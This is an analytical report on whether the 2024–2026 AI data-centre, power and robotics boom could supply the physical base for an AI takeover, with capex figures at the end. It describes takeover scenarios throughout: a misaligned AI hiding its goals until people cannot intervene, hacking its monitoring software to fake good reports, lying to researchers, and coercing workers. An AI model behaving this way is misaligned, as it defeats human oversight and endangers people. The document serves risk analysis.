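# The AI infrastructure boom of 2024–2026 and the physical base for an AI takeover

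## What is the argument, and what does it reply to?

In the AI infrastructure boom of 2024–2026, companies that develop or sell artificial intelligence (AI) are building data centres, which are large buildings full of computer chips, and arranging electricity supplies for them. The largest builders are the hyperscalers, the companies that run cloud data centres on the largest scale, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta. Investors are also funding humanoid robots, which are shaped roughly like people so that they can work in human workplaces with human tools.

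The boom bears on an older debate about whether AI systems could take control of the world from people. One common reason for doubt is that an AI would need a large amount of physical equipment, and people would notice the build-up and stop it (the build-up objection). A common reply is that people will build the equipment themselves for ordinary commercial reasons, so an AI would not need to build anything in secret or reveal its intent (the commercial build-out reply).

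### Misaligned AI, takeover and the off switch

A misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would reject. Developers train a modern AI system by rewarding some behaviour and discouraging other behaviour, rather than writing its goals directly, so the resulting goals may differ from the ones they had in mind. Researchers use the word "misaligned" in several senses. In the sense that matters for takeover, which *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) defines, a system is misaligned if it "optimizes for undesirable effects in the real world". A chatbot that gives a wrong answer through lack of skill is not misaligned in this sense. A system can be dangerous without being conscious, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes the belief that it must be conscious as a common misconception.

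A takeover means that AI systems gain lasting control over the world against people's will. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) describes this as humanity losing control over its future. It gives the usual reason for expecting an AI to seek such control, which is that power and resources are useful for almost any goal, so systems with very different goals might all try to acquire them. How likely this is remains an open question. Rose Hadshar, who reviewed the evidence in 2023, thought that nobody could be extremely confident either that such power-seeking poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. People could also use a perfectly obedient AI to seize power, which is a serious but separate problem.

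Software seems easy to stop. An AI model is a very large file of numbers that does nothing until chips process it. The chips stop in a power cut, which people can live through. People also make the chips, own the buildings, run the power stations and replace the parts that fail. Alexey Turchin, who writes on existential risk, notes in *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* that an AI running on a few data centres is exposed to airstrikes, sabotage, kill-switch codes and power cuts.

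### The build-up objection

The best-known form of the objection is a reply to Holden Karnofsky's essay *AI Could Defeat All of Us Combined*, from his blog Cold Takes. Karnofsky argued that AI systems no more capable than people could defeat humanity through their numbers. For illustration, he assumed that a human-level system takes about 10^30 arithmetic operations to train and about 10^14 operations per second to run. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 10^16 seconds of running time, or roughly 300 million years. The computing power that trained the system could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year each, a workforce equal to about 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population.

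That workforce would still be software on other people's machines, which Karnofsky grants makes matters harder for the AIs. If their hostility became obvious, people could attack or shut down the few places that hold most of the servers. The AIs in his scenario therefore need an "AI headquarters", property they control where they can safely run servers and factories, do research, and build robots and military equipment. They might recruit human allies to rent or buy the site. It would then officially belong to people, and the authorities would find the danger hard to detect. The AIs might instead disguise what a company's own servers are doing, or make a deal with a government.

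Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, found this step impossible to believe. In his article *Why I'm not worried about AI taking over the world*, he argued that controlling the world takes manpower, infrastructure and natural resources, and that a rogue AI would start with none of them. He noted that few if any robots had the dexterity to mend overhead power lines or replace failing servers. In the discussion under the article, he responded to Karnofsky's suggestion that AIs might develop enough military equipment to overpower civilisation by asking what an AI with a trillion dollars and the virtual labour of a million workers would do next.

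The AI cannot just hire people and start building factories for killer robots. Almost everywhere in the developed world, a large factory needs a permit, and the local authorities will want to meet the chief executive and learn what the factory is for. The project also needs many skilled workers, who would work out what they were building and become suspicious. Some would tell the government, which would probably close the factory before the robot army was large enough to be dangerous. On a remote Pacific island, the AI would first have to build ports and airports, which might take years, and the US government would notice large deliveries to a place where nobody had lived before. Small secret workshops around the world could make small arms, but Lee thought that a global war also needs heavy equipment, which requires large sites. He concluded that any non-state actor attempting this, superintelligent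 or not, would "get noticed and stopped long before it becomes a global threat". He added that an AI smarter than he is might think of something he could not.

An AI might try to talk people into helping. The discussion under another of Lee's articles at Understanding AI includes two answers to this. The first is that if several employees of one company began getting oddly specific questions from a stranger, the company would probably notice and tell its staff to stop talking. The second is that people trust people they know and have met, while an AI starts with no friends and cannot meet anyone face to face. One reader was unconvinced and asked whether large organisations have really been so good at resisting phishing emails.

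People who take the risk of takeover seriously, including Turchin, have made much the same observation about visibility. He thinks an AI that meant to do without people would need robots that build more robots, on a scale comparable to the whole world economy, and that the main difficulty would be chip factories. If the AI built all this from conventional machinery, people would see the work and attack it before it was finished. "Hiding it could be difficult," he writes, even underground or with a national government under the AI's control. He thinks this is why older takeover scenarios relied on nanotechnology, microscopic machines that could multiply unseen within weeks.

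Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the US research organisation RAND, started out sceptical but reached a related conclusion. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), he describes his team's study of how an AI might use nuclear weapons, pathogens or greenhouse gases to cause human extinction. They found that the AI would need four things: the goal of causing extinction, control over the physical systems that create the threat, the ability to get human help and hide its actions for long enough, and the ability to keep operating without human support. Extinction requires more than takeover, however. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that once people have lost control, an AI would not need to do the rest quickly.

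### The commercial build-out reply

In Lee's thought experiment, the AI itself applies for the factory's permit, recruits the workers and takes the deliveries, and at each step somebody has reason to ask what the factory is for. If a car manufacturer applied to build a robot factory instead, the local authority could meet the chief executive, ask the same question and be told truthfully that the company intends to sell robots. The workers would know what they were making and see nothing wrong with it. The project would not raise the suspicions Lee describes, because they all depend on somebody finding its purpose strange. Turchin allows for this case by including a takeover in a fully robotised world, where every household already owns a robot, among the few alternatives to nanotechnology that might avoid detection.

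The reply has four premises:

1. A takeover needs a physical base: the chips, buildings, power supply, robots, factories and mines that AI systems need in order to run, act and multiply.
2. Competition between companies and between countries will lead people to build that base.
3. A misaligned AI can behave well while they build it.
4. By the time the AI's aims show, people can no longer stop it.

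Both sides accept that a takeover needs a physical base. If they are wrong, and an AI could win early with stolen money, hacking and an engineered virus, then the objection fails and needs no reply. The size of the base needed depends on the kind of takeover. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, coined the term "self-sufficient AI" for AI systems and infrastructure that could keep running and growing if every human died. An AI that killed everyone before reaching that point would destroy itself too. But Cotra wrote in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence in January 2026 that she also considers it plausible that AI systems could control the world while still depending on people for key physical tasks. That kind of takeover would need a smaller base.

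The reply to Lee depends mostly on the premise about competition. Karnofsky's scenario already included it. He expects people to do most of the work of making AI systems numerous and powerful "because doing so is profitable". Cotra expects AI companies, chip factories and their suppliers to race to automate their own operations as soon as AI can do the work. 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)* describes a world in which robots can do any physical job and companies rush to build billions of them. National rivalry adds a second motive. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects great pressure to build such a robot economy, because whoever did so first would gain enormous economic and military advantages. He told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez in September 2025 that he expects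 the early construction to use millions of paid human workers.

The least familiar of the four premises is that the AI would behave well in the meantime. Supporters of this premise argue that an AI that understood its situation would benefit from hiding its goals until people could no longer interfere. Cotra had earlier argued in the Cold Takes essay *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* that training can reward a system for appearing safe.

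Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-term effects of AI, put all four premises together in June 2023, in Dwarkesh Patel's podcast episode *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*. He distinguished an AI that attempts a takeover early, when it must rely on hacking or biological weapons, from one that "just waits" while people build more chip factories, computers and robots. Giant server farms are few and easy to identify, so an AI that already controlled the software on them might do better to stay there and let people keep supplying it. Patel asked why anyone would permit a robot army. Shulman answered that countries that distrust each other would each authorise the build-up for fear of being left helpless. His scenario ends with a largely automated military disobeying an order.

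*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and others published in 2025, turns the same idea into a story about a fictional US company called OpenBrain. In the ending in which the company keeps racing, its misaligned AI cites competition with China as a reason to deploy it ever more widely. According to the summary, this is not difficult, because wider deployment is "what the humans wanted to do anyways". The United States then uses the AI to industrialise quickly and manufacture robots, and the AI attacks once there are enough of them. A scenario like this can show that its premises are consistent, but not that any of them is true.

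### A weak version and a strong version

The reply can support a weak claim or a strong one. The weak claim is that people will build the base, so the absence of secret factories should not reassure anyone. It rests only on the need for a base and on the competition that leads people to build one. If this claim holds, it is enough to defeat Lee's argument from permits and suspicious workers. The strong claim adds that there will be no warning and no chance to act. It also requires that the AI successfully hides its goals and that people can no longer stop it by the time they find out.

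Few proponents hold the strong version. Karnofsky guesses that people will see some warning signs but doubts that these will be enough, since in revolutions and civil wars people can go from not fighting to fighting very quickly once they see a chance to win together. A reader of the essay pointed out that the comparison also works in the other direction, because people who saw a takeover coming would have a strong common interest in resisting it, which the parties to a civil war do not. In a later Cold Takes essay, *Why Would AI Aim to Defeat Humanity*, Karnofsky compares the risk to that of a coup, where the plotters hide whatever would give them away and the signs that do appear are easy to misread. Cotra thinks that an AI attempting a takeover in the near future would have to take steps towards self-sufficiency, which people could watch for.

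The plot of *AI 2027* does not fit the strong version either, because the people in charge get a warning and have a chance to act. The company's researchers discover that the AI has been lying to them about research that could expose its goals, and the news leaks and causes a public outcry. The people in charge can still fall back on a less capable model at that point, but in the racing ending they decide against it, partly because China is only a few months behind.

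Shulman comes closest to the strong version, but in his account the critical failure is one of computer security, and it happens before any robots exist. People train, monitor and inspect an AI with software. If the AI can hack the computers that run this software, people will keep getting good reports after the controls have stopped working. The hack might leave traces, but the person best placed to notice them would be a security engineer, not Lee's local planning official, who would have nothing to see.

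Lee accepts more of the reply than the title of his article suggests. He finds it "totally plausible" that people would be in trouble if they put AI in charge of everything and it turned against them. He thinks they should keep AI from controlling weapons and other key infrastructure, and he prefers this to trying to prevent the creation of hostile AI. A physical base can exist without an AI controlling it, so Lee's policy would make the fourth premise false even if the other three were true. He also admits that people may lack the foresight and discipline to carry out the policy.

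One of his readers objected that the policy would give up a large part of the productivity gains from AI and robotics, and that making AI safe would be cheaper in the long run. Another proposed banning robots with human-level dexterity, so that computers would always need people to maintain them. A third thought it would be enough to require an on-site human operator for repair robots, perhaps one for every ten machines. The second reader answered that there would be strong incentives to cheat, and that an inspector can spot skilful robot hands far more easily than a hidden wireless connection. All these rules have to withstand the same competition that the reply relies on. A company or army that hands control to its AI may work faster than one that keeps a person in charge of every ten robots.

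### What the boom can be evidence for

The infrastructure boom is evidence about the second premise, that competition will lead people to build the base. Before the boom, a sceptic could reasonably ask who would pay for so much equipment. Large orders for chips, buildings and power stations now show that companies will pay for those parts of the base. The orders are weaker evidence about the rest, because a company that wants computing power enough to pay for a data centre may not be willing to pay for an automated mine, or to let an AI run one without supervision.

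The boom is not evidence that any AI is misaligned. The reason can be put in terms of probability. Write P(A | B) for the probability of A given that B is true. Then:

P(misaligned | boom) / P(aligned | boom) = [P(boom | misaligned) / P(boom | aligned)] × [P(misaligned) / P(aligned)]

The last bracket contains the odds of misalignment before considering the boom, and the bracket before it measures how much the boom should change them. If companies build data centres because they expect to make money, they will build just as many whether their AI systems are aligned or misaligned, so the ratio in that bracket is 1 and the odds don't change. Someone who thought the odds were one to nine before reading about the latest giant data centre should still think so afterwards. This point is essential to the reply, according to which people build for their own reasons, so anyone who treats the construction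 as a sign of an AI's hidden influence has abandoned the second premise.

There could be an indirect connection. *AI 2027* supposes that an international race leads developers to cut corners on safety, and the same race might also drive the spending. But evidence that developers are cutting corners would have to come from how they train and test their systems, not from the size of their data centers.

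The boom also leaves open whether or when anyone will complete the physical base. In their 2026 debate, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee had the same spending and early humanoid robots to go on. Cotra thought self-sufficient AI was more likely than not within ten years, while Lee put the chance at under 10% within twenty.

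## What would an AI need in order to run without people?

The first premise of the commercial build-out reply is that a takeover needs a physical base. The size of that base depends on what the AI must be able to do, and the most demanding standard is self-sufficiency. Cotra's test in Planned Obsolescence is whether the AIs "could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely" without people. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) includes in the base the chips the AIs run on, the industries that make and power those chips, and robots that can build and maintain those industries.

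Under this definition, the AIs must both survive and grow. Equipment wears out, so they would have to keep repairing and replacing it just to keep running. At first, they could fit more copies of themselves on the same chips by shrinking their models or improving their code. Cotra expects those gains to run out, after which the AIs would need more mines, chip plants, buildings and power stations to keep growing.

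The definition also depends on which jobs people have handed over. An AI might be able to run a power station that people still run. If those people died, the AI would have to build and deploy robots before the grid failed, which Cotra thinks it might struggle to do. People could therefore prevent an AI from becoming self-sufficient by keeping some of the jobs, however capable the AI became.

### The layers of the base

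The running chips are the layer closest to the AI, and in a large data centre some of them are always failing. In a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, the processors that do most AI computing, something fails every 15 to 18 minutes, and one failed machine often halts an entire training run. *HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz et al., 2026) describes how Google deals with these failures. Google's system reads the failed machine's test results and error messages and predicts which of its more than 100 replaceable parts is faulty. A technician then makes the repair, which may only mean unplugging a part and plugging it back in. If the machine still fails its tests after several rounds, expert technicians take over the diagnosis. The system has cut downtime on GPU machines by 18.3%. AI already does a good part of the diagnosis, but people still do the repairs by hand.

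A data centre without technicians would decline gradually. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites an IBM report of hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month, with many failures needing repair by the vendor. If every machine had that chance of failing each month and none were repaired, about 54% (0.95^12) to 78% (0.98^12) would still be working after a year. An AI with a few capable robots could slow the decline by using parts from failed machines to repair others.

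Electricity would probably fail sooner. Inside the data centre, a small number of engineers and mechanics look after the cooling equipment, generators and backup power around the clock. Quartz (2026) reports that Meta expects to keep about 500 permanent workers at its Louisiana site and that Microsoft plans up to 600 at La Porte, Indiana, while projections for the site at Abilene, Texas, are in the low hundreds. Pitcock (2026), in *AI Data Centers Create Local Jobs*, says sites typically have more than a thousand, but he is an Oracle executive making the case for data centres to the towns that host them.

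Far more people work outside data centres, running power stations, mending transmission lines and producing fuel. The International Energy Agency (IEA) counted more than 76 million energy workers in 2024, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *World Energy Employment 2025*. An AI would not need all of them, because the count includes people who make vehicles or improve the energy efficiency of buildings, and most of the world's energy goes to uses unrelated to AI. But a gas power station needs gas wells, pipelines and spare turbine parts, so supplying electricity to even one data centre takes many more people than the data centre employs.

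Robots might take over the physical work in both places, but people still build and repair the robots and do the small jobs around them. Lee notes that a factory can often use a simple, cheap robot fixed to the floor if it pays somebody to set a box of parts beside the robot. Robots could eventually help make more robots, though Epoch AI, in *How fast could robot production scale up?*, expects this to matter only after people have deployed many capable ones.

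No company makes an advanced AI chip by itself. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes TSMC as central to advanced chip production and packaging, and as reliant on ASML for the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns. A few Korean and US firms make the high-bandwidth memory that the processors need. South Korean memory makers in turn depend on imported machinery and chemicals, according to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026), and a chip maker that loses a supplier cannot quickly approve another. Lee assumes that machines already do most of the routine work inside chip plants. People remain there because the machines sometimes break, and when they do, someone with very specific knowledge has to be on site, even at night.

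The chip plants in turn need refined materials. Cotra's example is high-purity quartz, which manufacturers get from specialised mines and turn into silicon wafers. Power lines, motors and batteries need copper, lithium, cobalt and nickel. People operate and maintain the mines and refineries, drive the trucks, crew the ships and unload the cargo. Data centres also employ logistics staff to order parts and receive deliveries.

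Today's supply chain, described above, is unlikely to be the smallest possible one. Companies built it to make very good chips cheaply. An AI without competitors could accept slower machines that are easier to build, and it might need fewer suppliers. Nobody has shown how much smaller such a chain could be.

### How many people could an AI not do without?

Self-sufficiency is all-or-nothing, so Cotra also proposes measuring partial dependence by the number of people without whom the AI population would fail. In her debate with Lee, she guessed that this number is now in the tens of millions. She would like someone to map the whole production chain, count the people, machines and power stations needed to sustain millions of AIs, and track how the number of people changes over time.

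This number captures something that output alone does not. In a later post in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra points out that if people stopped working in any major sector of the economy today, output would fall by 100%, just as it would have in the year 1000, because machines such as tractors still need people. She calls it "adequacy" when machines can first produce anything at all in a sector without people, "parity" when losing the AIs would slow the sector more than losing the people, and "supremacy" when output would rise if the people left. If a country automated all of its farming except for one essential job done by ten people, its farming would not have reached adequacy, because nothing would grow without them. But anyone who wanted to control the country's food would need the cooperation of ten people instead of millions.

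Cotra thinks the threat changes once AI needs only thousands or hundreds of people to keep running. It is hard to see how an AI could recruit tens of millions of people in secret, or force them to work without first controlling whole countries. But a single large company could employ a few thousand. At that size, she argues, a group of coerced people or willing defectors becomes a serious part of any takeover scenario. They might not need to be experts. She describes an AI population that depends on a thousand unskilled workers who wear head cameras and earpieces and follow the AI's instructions, while millions of robots do most of the physical work.

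Lee partly agrees. He thinks an AI could run a society of willing people with earpieces a decade or more before robots can do everything that people do, though he hopes people would not put up with it. But he disputes the number of people it would need. He first estimated tens of millions, and when pressed said he did not know whether it was millions or hundreds of millions, but that it was more than thousands. He was thinking of jobs such as logging, climbing telephone poles to replace fibre-optic cables and moving through crawl spaces to connect them. A robot might do 99% of such a job and still need a person for the rest, and that person has to be in the right place, such as at a mine in Chile if the AI needs something from it.

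The number of workers needed depends on where the work is as well as how much there is. If 10,000 mines, substations and factories each needed five minutes of human work a day, at unpredictable times, the work would add up to about 830 hours. About 100 people could do it in eight-hour shifts if it were all in one building, but spread over 10,000 distant sites, it would take at least 10,000 people. Automating 99% of the hours can therefore leave far more than 1% of the workers in place. The total also has to include the people who provide the workers' food, housing and medical care.

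Lee's argument is strongest against an AI that is still working in secret or with few allies. Human governments have directed the labour of tens of millions of people, many of them unwilling. An AI that already controlled a government might be able to do the same, and could then depend on many more people than Cotra's thousands.

### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Lee's second objection is that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity would quite possibly need decades to restart the plants. Thousands of people in Taiwan each know some very specific thing, such as the settings one machine needs to avoid a certain problem. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, similarly says that much of the knowledge in the chip supply chain is in the heads of engineers, who pass it on through apprenticeship,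 and that other organisations have found it difficult to copy.

Cotra replies that companies will already have trained AI systems on this knowledge, because automating the Taiwanese worker's job is profitable. Cotra also argues that AI systems may become so good at learning that they can manage without it. They would read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

Google's repair system is a small example that supports the first reply. Wen and colleagues trained it on faults that experts had labelled and on records of what technicians did to each machine and whether it then passed its next test, so the model now contains some of the technicians' experience. But experts need many months to produce the labels for each new type of machine, and gathering enough data to train a strong model from scratch can take over a year, although starting with a model trained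 on older machines shortens the wait. Trial and error would be slower in chipmaking, because a test soon shows whether a repair worked, while an advanced chip goes through hundreds of steps over weeks or months before anybody knows whether it is good.

Against the second reply, AI Impacts argues that if an AI killed everyone before learning to make chips, it would be risking its future on skills it had never tested. To be confident, it would have to practise first, and people would notice an AI making chips or running its own electricity grid much more easily than they would notice it lying about its goals.

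The reply about the commercial build-out applies here too. If a chip company used an AI to run a plant, the AI could practise openly at the company's expense. The strength of Lee's second objection therefore depends on whether companies eventually automate the chip plants. In his thought experiment, the employees vanish before that happens.

### Winning control, keeping it and surviving alone

An AI would need different amounts of equipment to win control of the world, to keep that control, and to survive if every human died. People often conflate these requirements when they argue about the physical base.

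Winning control might need the least physical infrastructure, so the first premise is least secure for this purpose. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, lists ways in which an AI might gain power, and several of them, such as hacking, making money and influencing politics, need no factories. An AI might rely mainly on peaceful means such as selling useful goods and services. But he warns that getting power is far from trivial for an AI that seeks it. Developing new weapons or other technology can take laboratories, workers and physical experiments, and infrastructure on that scale is noticeable. Whether an AI could win without it depends on how well the AI can hack and persuade, and on how good the defences are by then.

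To keep control for years, an AI would need a steady supply of power and parts, and the people who provide them could strike or sabotage the equipment. Control could still last, as Cotra grants, partly because people may come to depend on the AI too. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes an organisation with the legal authority and physical access to switch off an AI, but no workable way to carry on without it. If hospitals, banks and deliveries all run through the AI, its operators may be very reluctant to switch it off. Fallback systems and staff who still know how to do the work would make that decision easier.

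Workers' leverage would also depend on which layer they work in. If power-station workers walked out, the AI could be in trouble within hours or days. If chip workers walked out, it would have much longer, since AI Impacts puts the lifetime of a GPU at about five to seven years. An AI that could keep the electricity on would have years to find replacements for everyone else. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) argues that the dependence of machine industry in space on resources under human control is "neither binary nor permanent", because it declines as the machines learn to make more of what they need. An AI's dependence on people would decline in the same way on Earth.

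An AI would need the most to survive human extinction, because nobody would be left to do even the last 1% of any job. The AI Impacts article calls killing everyone too early suicide for the AI, but one reader objected that it overlooks obvious partial solutions. An AI left alone on Earth would still have all the chips, solar panels and vehicles that people had made. A small population of AIs might run a few chips on solar power, without any grid, and spend decades rebuilding the rest with salvaged robots. If so, an AI could survive on a much smaller physical base than today's data centres need. It would still need robots that can do unfamiliar repairs without help, and relying on such a plan without testing it would be an enormous risk.

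It may also be hard to tell when the base is complete. Cotra expects an ambiguous period in which AIs and robots do most of the work, people do a few scattered tasks, and nobody is sure how replaceable those people are. A company has no commercial reason to test this by operating without any workers.

### Automated equipment is easier to take over

Carlsmith thinks that automated factories, vehicles, weapons and electricity grids would, other things equal, be much easier for a misaligned AI to control than infrastructure that needs human labour. To use a power station with a human crew, an AI would have to get the crew to cooperate. It could pay them, make them promises, persuade them or threaten them, but any of them might refuse or call the police. If software runs the whole station, the AI only needs control of the software, which the owner may already have given it.

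Even with automation, security engineers would still defend the software, and Carlsmith stresses that an AI's skill at hacking only matters relative to the defences of its time. A power station with no staff is also useless to the AI once it breaks down, unless robots can repair it. For this reason he considers general-purpose robots and flexible automated manufacturing especially important, as they would give an AI many more options for what to build and do. A new data centre gives an AI more computing power but does not by itself reduce the number of people the AI depends on.

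Data centres, power deals and humanoid robots are the most visible parts of the infrastructure boom. The table shows which layers each might supply, though a layer that has a supplier may still need people to operate it.

| Layer | What people do in it today | Part of the boom that might supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Running chips | Install and monitor servers | Data centres |
| Power and cooling | Run power stations, maintain grids and cooling equipment, produce fuel | Power deals for generation; data centres for cooling |
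| Repair | Replace and reconnect faulty parts, take over difficult diagnoses | Humanoid robots, if they become skilled enough |
| Robots | Build and repair them, and do the small jobs around them | Humanoid robots, if they can help to build more robots |
| Chip plants and their tools | Fix and adjust machines, build new plants and tools | None directly; orders for chips help to pay for plants that people still run |
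| Refined materials | Run refineries, chemical works and wafer plants | None |
| Mines | Operate and maintain equipment at scattered sites | None |
| Transport | Drive, crew ships, load and unload | None |

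## How much is being spent, and do ordinary business motives explain it?

Capital expenditure, or capex, is the money a company spends on lasting assets such as buildings, servers and power equipment. It is a good test of the reply's second premise, that competition will lead people to build the physical base, because companies publish it every quarter and lose money if they spend it badly.

### What the companies spend

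Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta spent a combined total of just over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Charles Fitzgerald compiled that total from their results in *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). The table gives annual figures in billions of dollars. The 2025 figures come from his April scoreboard, also titled *Follow the CAPEX* (Platformonomics, 2026). The 2024 figures are calculated from the growth rates in Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective* and, for Amazon, from Fitzgerald's total for that year. Oracle's figures come from the company's accounts and its December 2025 plan. They cover financial years ending in May, seven months earlier than the others, and the total excludes them.

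| Company | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (company guidance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | about 83 | 135 | about 220 |
| Microsoft | about 76 | 118 | about 170 |
| Alphabet | about 53 | 92 | 195–205 |
| Meta | about 39 | 72 | 135–145 |
| Total of these four | about 250 | 416 | 720–740 |
| Oracle (years to May) | 7 | 21 | about 50 |

The four had spent more than $515 billion by the end of September, so they can meet their guidance by spending about as much in the fourth quarter as they did in the third. Their guidance for 2027 does not yet include figures. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks combined spending of a trillion dollars is likely.

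TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm, estimates the combined capital spending of nine companies: the five in the table and China's ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. Its October 2026 estimate, reported in Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*, is $957 billion in 2026, up 106% from the year before, and more than $1.5 trillion in 2027, up another 60%.

The two totals use different methods, so the difference between them is not a reliable measure of what Oracle and the Chinese companies spend. TrendForce makes its own estimates. In May, for example, TrendForce (2026) expected Amazon's cloud business to spend more than $230 billion in 2026, when Amazon's own guidance was $200 billion. Even counts of the same companies differ. Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026) cites a Bloomberg calculation of $359 billion for Amazon, Microsoft,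 Alphabet and Meta in 2025, against Fitzgerald's $416 billion. Comparing Bloomberg's 2025 figure with Fitzgerald's for 2026 would make spending appear to have doubled, when on Fitzgerald's own figures it rose by about 75%.

Not all of this money goes into AI. Amazon's $220 billion includes robots, semiconductors and satellites (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). Its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), accounted for about two-thirds of its capex in the third quarter. But capex leaves out some data centres that a company will use without owning. According to Fitzgerald, Meta is putting up only 20% of the expected $41 billion cost of data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas, and will pay rent on them from 2028 and 2029.

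### How much of the rise is higher prices?

Memory chips have become so expensive that spending figures now overstate how much the companies are building. AI servers need DRAM, which holds the data a processor is working on, and NAND flash, which stores data for longer. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026), published in August, estimates that contract prices for server DRAM rose by 64% in the second half of 2025 and will rise by roughly another 270% in 2026. TrendForce expects DRAM and NAND flash together to account for 47% of the cloud companies' capital spending in 2026.

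A rough calculation suggests that higher memory prices could account for much of the growth in capex. If memory costs three times as much on average in 2026 as in 2025, and other prices stay the same, the $47 of every $100 of capex that goes on memory buys what about $16 would have bought a year earlier. The whole $100 then buys what $69 would have bought. TrendForce's August forecast was for capex to grow by 98% in 2026, which would be about 36% at constant prices. In April the research firm Gartner (2026) expected a smaller rise in DRAM prices, of 125%. If that figure applied to all memory, capex would grow by about 46% at constant prices. In both cases, the companies are buying considerably more equipment than in 2025, but far less than twice as much.

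In August TrendForce forecast that capex would grow by 50% in 2027 and that memory's share of it would rise from 47% to 68%. If capex is $100 in 2026, it would be $150 in 2027, and spending on memory would rise from $47 to $102. Spending on the rest of the physical base, including processors, buildings and power equipment, would fall from $53 to $48. The supply of server memory, measured by how much data it can hold, would grow by only 27%.

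These shares may be wrong. TrendForce's total for 2027 was then about $1.3 trillion, and 68% of that is nearly $900 billion. Gartner expected worldwide memory sales to pass $1 trillion in 2027, so nine companies would have to buy most of the world's memory, leaving little for phones, personal computers and other data centres. The 2026 share is more plausible, since it comes to about half of the $837 billion that Gartner expected for all memory.

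TrendForce recently raised its forecast for 2027 spending growth from 50% to 60%, but most of this increase doesn't reflect more equipment either. The Chinese finance site 金融界, in *2027年全球前九大超大型云端服务供应商资本支出总额有望突破1.5万亿美元* (2026), lists three reasons for it: more expensive servers, shortages that raise the price of parts, and suppliers' demands for payment in advance, which move spending to an earlier year without adding servers.

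High prices support the commercial build-out reply in one way and weaken it in another. A company that keeps buying memory after the price has tripled must want it very badly, which supports the premise about motives. But the physical base consists of machines, and their number has grown much more slowly than the spending.

### What the companies say they want

Cloud computing companies mostly point to demand from customers. Amazon (2026) reports that sales at its cloud business, AWS, rose by 39% to $46 billion in the third quarter, the fastest growth in almost five years. "Customers are gobbling it up," Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors, according to D'Innocenzio. He said that Amazon installs an AI chip about every 14 seconds, which is more than 6,000 a day. The business journalist 鲍 (2026) reports in *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* that AWS has $578 billion in unfulfilled orders, more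 than three years of its current sales. The Chinese financial news service 财联社 reports in *微软，业绩全面超预期* (2026) that sales at Microsoft's cloud business, Azure, grew by 48%, and that a shortage of computing power has held back Microsoft's AI services for years. According to Fitzgerald, Microsoft cut its 2026 guidance by $5 billion in October because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity.

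The other motive is fear of falling behind, which matters more to the reply because rivalry keeps companies from meeting demand at a slower pace. Jassy told investors that it might be more convenient to spread the spending over 25 years, but "that's not the world that we live in", and that Amazon had to invest to keep its lead. Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, told investors in July 2024 that underinvesting was a much greater risk than overinvesting. If every company reasons this way, each may build more than it would without competitors, and none can safely slow down alone.

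Executives have an interest in telling shareholders that the money is well spent, so their statements are weaker evidence than signed orders. But some of the orders come from other AI companies. The new AWS agreements Amazon announced with its results include deals with Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Oracle. An order from OpenAI shows that OpenAI and its investors expect people to pay for AI later, which is less direct evidence of demand than an order from a bank or hospital that already uses AI every day.

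Meta's spending is less supported by current sales. The company says its new AI product, Muse, takes a great deal of computing power to run. It says it expects to cut the cost of running Muse to less than a tenth of the current level within a year, which would allow Muse to become profitable as sales grow. Companies often sell a new product at a loss at first, but few have spent about $140 billion in a year while doing so.

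### Is superintelligence an ordinary business aim?

Some of the people paying for the boom want more than higher sales. Meta's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, introduced its third-quarter results by describing progress towards "personal superintelligence for everyone", according to Meta (2026). Superintelligence usually means AI far more capable than people at almost everything. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest buyers of computing power, also expect to build AI at least as capable as people. A cloud company may therefore be selling computing power for ordinary business reasons to a customer that plans to build such AI.

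Selling computing power to outside customers is enough to explain most of the spending. Three of the four companies do this, and the fourth, Meta, accounts for about a fifth of their combined spending guidance for 2026. Fitzgerald counted no mentions of superintelligence by Amazon or Alphabet executives when they presented their results in October. An executive might also believe in superintelligence, however, and see no reason to bring it up with shareholders.

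Governments also have their own reasons to support the spending. In its AI action plan of July 2025, the US administration presented AI as a race that the country had to win, and promised faster permits for data centres. Chinese companies are building quickly too. TrendForce expects the four Chinese companies it counts to increase their capex by more than 80% in 2026. It expects the largest increase from ByteDance, which is developing its own chips as well as building data centres. Commercial competition could explain much of this spending, but national rivalry makes it easier for a company to get land, permits and political protection.

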